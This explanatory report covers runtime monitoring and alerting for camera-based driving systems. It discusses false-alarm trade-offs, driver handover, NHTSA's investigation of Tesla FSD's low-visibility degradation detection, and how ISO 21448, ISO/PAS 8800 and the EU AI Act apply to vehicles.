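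Slowing down also suits conditions that last, such as fog. The car can choose a speed slow enough to stop within the distance its detector still covers reliably. If that distance shrinks to 60 metres, then with the delays in the table the car can travel at about 84 km/h with automatic braking, but only 49 km/h if it depends on the driver. Repeated false alarms make such a car slow and jerky. With TRIM at its 95% setting, which flagged three quarters of the error-free scans, it would brake almost constantly.

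Handing over to the driver takes much longer. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems that let the driver look away from the road, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to stop by itself. At 90 km/h, the car travels 250 metres in that time. A handover therefore works better for a fog bank that the system recognises early than for a pedestrian it has just failed to detect. The driver may not see any better than the camera in fog or glare, so the car should slow down as well.

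False alarms weaken the driver's response most directly, because drivers who have taken over many times unnecessarily may ignore the next alert. Very rare alarms cause a different problem, automation complacency. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes how drivers become less vigilant because the system handles routine driving smoothly.

A car that stops no longer needs to detect anything further ahead, but on a fast road it becomes an obstacle for everyone behind it. Pulling onto the shoulder is safer, although the car needs working perception to find a free space there. A warehouse robot can stop after every warning at little risk, so false alarms only slow it down.

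A remote operator can look at the camera images and decide how to proceed, but rarely in time to prevent a collision. If the operator needs ten seconds to open the video and understand the scene, the car in the example travels 250 metres, so it has to slow down or stop first. The operator sees the road through the car's own cameras, so glare that spoils the detector's input can also spoil the operator's view.

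False alarms take up operators' time. If each of 100 vehicles raises one alarm every ten minutes and each alarm takes 30 seconds to resolve, the alarms occupy five operators on average. If nearly all of these alarms are false, doubling the false alarms would nearly double the staff required, or leave vehicles with real problems waiting.

Needless braking is sometimes less harmful than it sounds. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed an inquiry into unexpected braking by 695,000 Tesla cars in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. This supports cautious use of automatic braking, but it provides little evidence about a monitor that would brake harder or more often than those cars did.

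### An automatic response that depends on the same cameras

In September 2026, Tesla released a feature that takes control from the driver to avoid a collision. The car can steer, brake or accelerate around a hazard ahead when braking alone may not be enough, according to Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026). It does this only on highways, below 85 mph (137 km/h), when the road isn't slippery and the system has detected no pedestrians or cyclists. It can also take over when the driver seems inattentive or appears to have switched off the driving software by accident.

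The accelerator has no effect during the manoeuvre, and light braking does not cancel it. The driver has to turn the steering wheel firmly to regain control. This prevents a startled driver from interrupting a correct manoeuvre, but it also makes a false alarm harder to override.

The condition about pedestrians shows a problem for any automatic response. If the software has overlooked a pedestrian on the shoulder, the condition is met and the car may swerve towards that person. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster* (2026), the feature uses the same vision software as normal driving, so one missed detection can affect both. Tesla has not published how often it expects the feature to intervene or how it handles false positives.

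### Tesla's degradation detection

NHTSA's investigation of another Tesla system is a detailed public account of warnings that came too late or not at all. The system, degradation detection, is meant to alert the driver when glare, fog or airborne dust impairs the cameras. It is part of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises.

Degradation detection checks visibility, not individual boxes. FSD is also not a single-frame detector, because it combines images from several cameras over time and plans a path. The case therefore provides no evidence about how well the monitors in earlier sections would work. The closest of these is Becker and colleagues' method, which estimates a detector's performance under current conditions.

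A visibility monitor can give drivers more time to respond by warning them before the detector misses anything. At 90 km/h, a driver alerted 200 metres before a fog bank has eight seconds to respond. But the monitor can't warn about a pedestrian whom the detector misses in clear air.

Tesla introduced the system in mid-2021, when it began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued at the time that vision had become so good that radar added more noise than information. Without radar, the driver became the main fallback when visibility was too poor for the cameras, so the timing of the alert mattered more.

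### The crashes that NHTSA reviewed

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17, 2024, after finding reports of four crashes in glare, fog or dust with FSD switched on. One crash killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, a step it must take before it can seek a recall (Reuters, *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes*, 2026). By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured.

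NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA does not give the warning times in seconds, so readers cannot calculate from its summary whether an attentive driver could have stopped.

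Tesla began developing an update to the system on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. It probably would not have changed the other six. NHTSA's engineering analysis covers both the original and the updated system. In March 2026, the agency still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

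We cannot tell from nine crashes how often the system fails, because we don't know how many times the cars encountered glare or fog. The summary also omits how often the system warned drivers in time or without cause. The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

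### The July 2026 information request

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, many of which concern the links in the response-time chain. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks for four intervals for each kind and severity of poor visibility:

- from the moment the obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides to stay on or switch off
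- from recognition until the alert
- from the alert until the system switches off.

It also asks whether the car brakes or steers before switching off. For each crash, it asks for the time between the last visibility alert and the impact, and the car's speed at impact.

NHTSA has also asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and whether Tesla tested how this affected drivers' ability to recognise the alert and respond. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver who isn't looking at the screen may notice it later or not at all. In the worked example, the car travels another 25 metres for every extra second the driver takes to notice.

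NHTSA also requests the figures needed to judge the monitor: counts of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the system, the thresholds Tesla used, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in its training and test data. It separately asks about every update since April 2023 that aimed to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, including whether each update also caused the system to miss more real cases.

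One request names an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Its contents are not public, and according to Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us"*, the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case.

The agency suspects that some drivers did not know that poor visibility had impaired FSD, or that they had to intervene. It lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether they are accurate. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". If drivers believe this, they have less reason to take over when fog appears, so a safe takeover depends more on the alert.

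### Tesla's position and the current status

Tesla holds that the driver is responsible. A footnote in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. According to FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech*, the company has argued in other proceedings that it repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. Tesla said in April 2025 that a new technique, "direct photon counting", eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind this claim.

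Tesla is right about how its formal documents describe the system, but a driver can supervise well only if the system's limits are visible in time. Tesla also checks drivers' attention with a cabin camera. Digital Trends notes that, according to the owner's manual, this camera does not monitor drivers when sunglasses hide their eyes. Drivers are especially likely to wear sunglasses in low sun, when the road cameras may also work less well.

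Outsiders can't check most of Tesla's technical case. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first answers secret permanently, including its analysis of how effective FSD is, arguing that publication would help competitors (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2024).

Tesla had until August 12, 2026 to answer the July requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including those on individual crashes, driver alerts and false positives. In mid-October, Digital Trends still listed the inquiry without an outcome. The investigation has not concluded, and NHTSA has not announced a finding that the system is defective.

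### What the standards require

Two international standards deal with such failures in road vehicles. ISO 21448:2022, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera facing low sun may work as designed and still fail to show a van. The standard calls circumstances like low sun "triggering conditions". Manufacturers have to identify them, reduce the risk and test the result. They can, for example, improve the sensors or software, restrict where the function operates, or hand control to the driver.

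ISO 21448 also requires manufacturers to set up, before release, a process for monitoring vehicles in the field, evaluating hazards that emerge during use and acting on them. Following a fleet over months or years is a different task from checking a detector's output ten times per second. The standard does not require a live monitor for missed objects or set a maximum share of errors that such a monitor may let through.

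ISO/PAS 8800:2024, a publicly available specification rather than a full standard, adds guidance for machine learning in vehicles. Under this guidance, the manufacturer has to maintain safety after release by collecting data from the field, checking whether conditions still match the assumptions made in development, and reassessing the system after changes. A live monitor can help, for example by recording the frames it flagged. Those recordings would leave out the errors the monitor missed, so the manufacturer would also need to label a sample of unflagged frames.

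Neither document is law by itself. A manufacturer that follows both still has to decide how many missed errors and false alarms are acceptable, and justify those limits.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk AI systems during use. Article 12 requires automatic logs, and Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can recognise anomalies and interrupt the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use a system must monitor its operation and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious enough risk. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life.

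Almost none of this applies directly to cars. Article 2(2) exempts products under the laws listed in Section B of Annex I from most of the Act, and that list includes the EU's rules for approving motor vehicles. Articles 107 and 109 instead require the European Commission to take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. The requirements on logs and human oversight could therefore apply to cars through those rules. The Commission does not have to consider Articles 26 and 72.

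Vehicle law also requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to monitor the vehicles' safety in service and report serious incidents to the authorities (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426).

Detectors outside vehicles can fall under the AI Act directly, but the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in road traffic management. For AI in products covered by Annex I, it postponed them from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

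China will regulate some automated cars sooner, when its mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 takes effect on July 1, 2027. Digital Trends reports that the standard sets requirements for responding to hazards and interacting with the driver, with tests by outside organisations. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which do not need a driver to watch the road constantly while they operate. FSD (Supervised) relies on constant supervision, so it falls below those levels.
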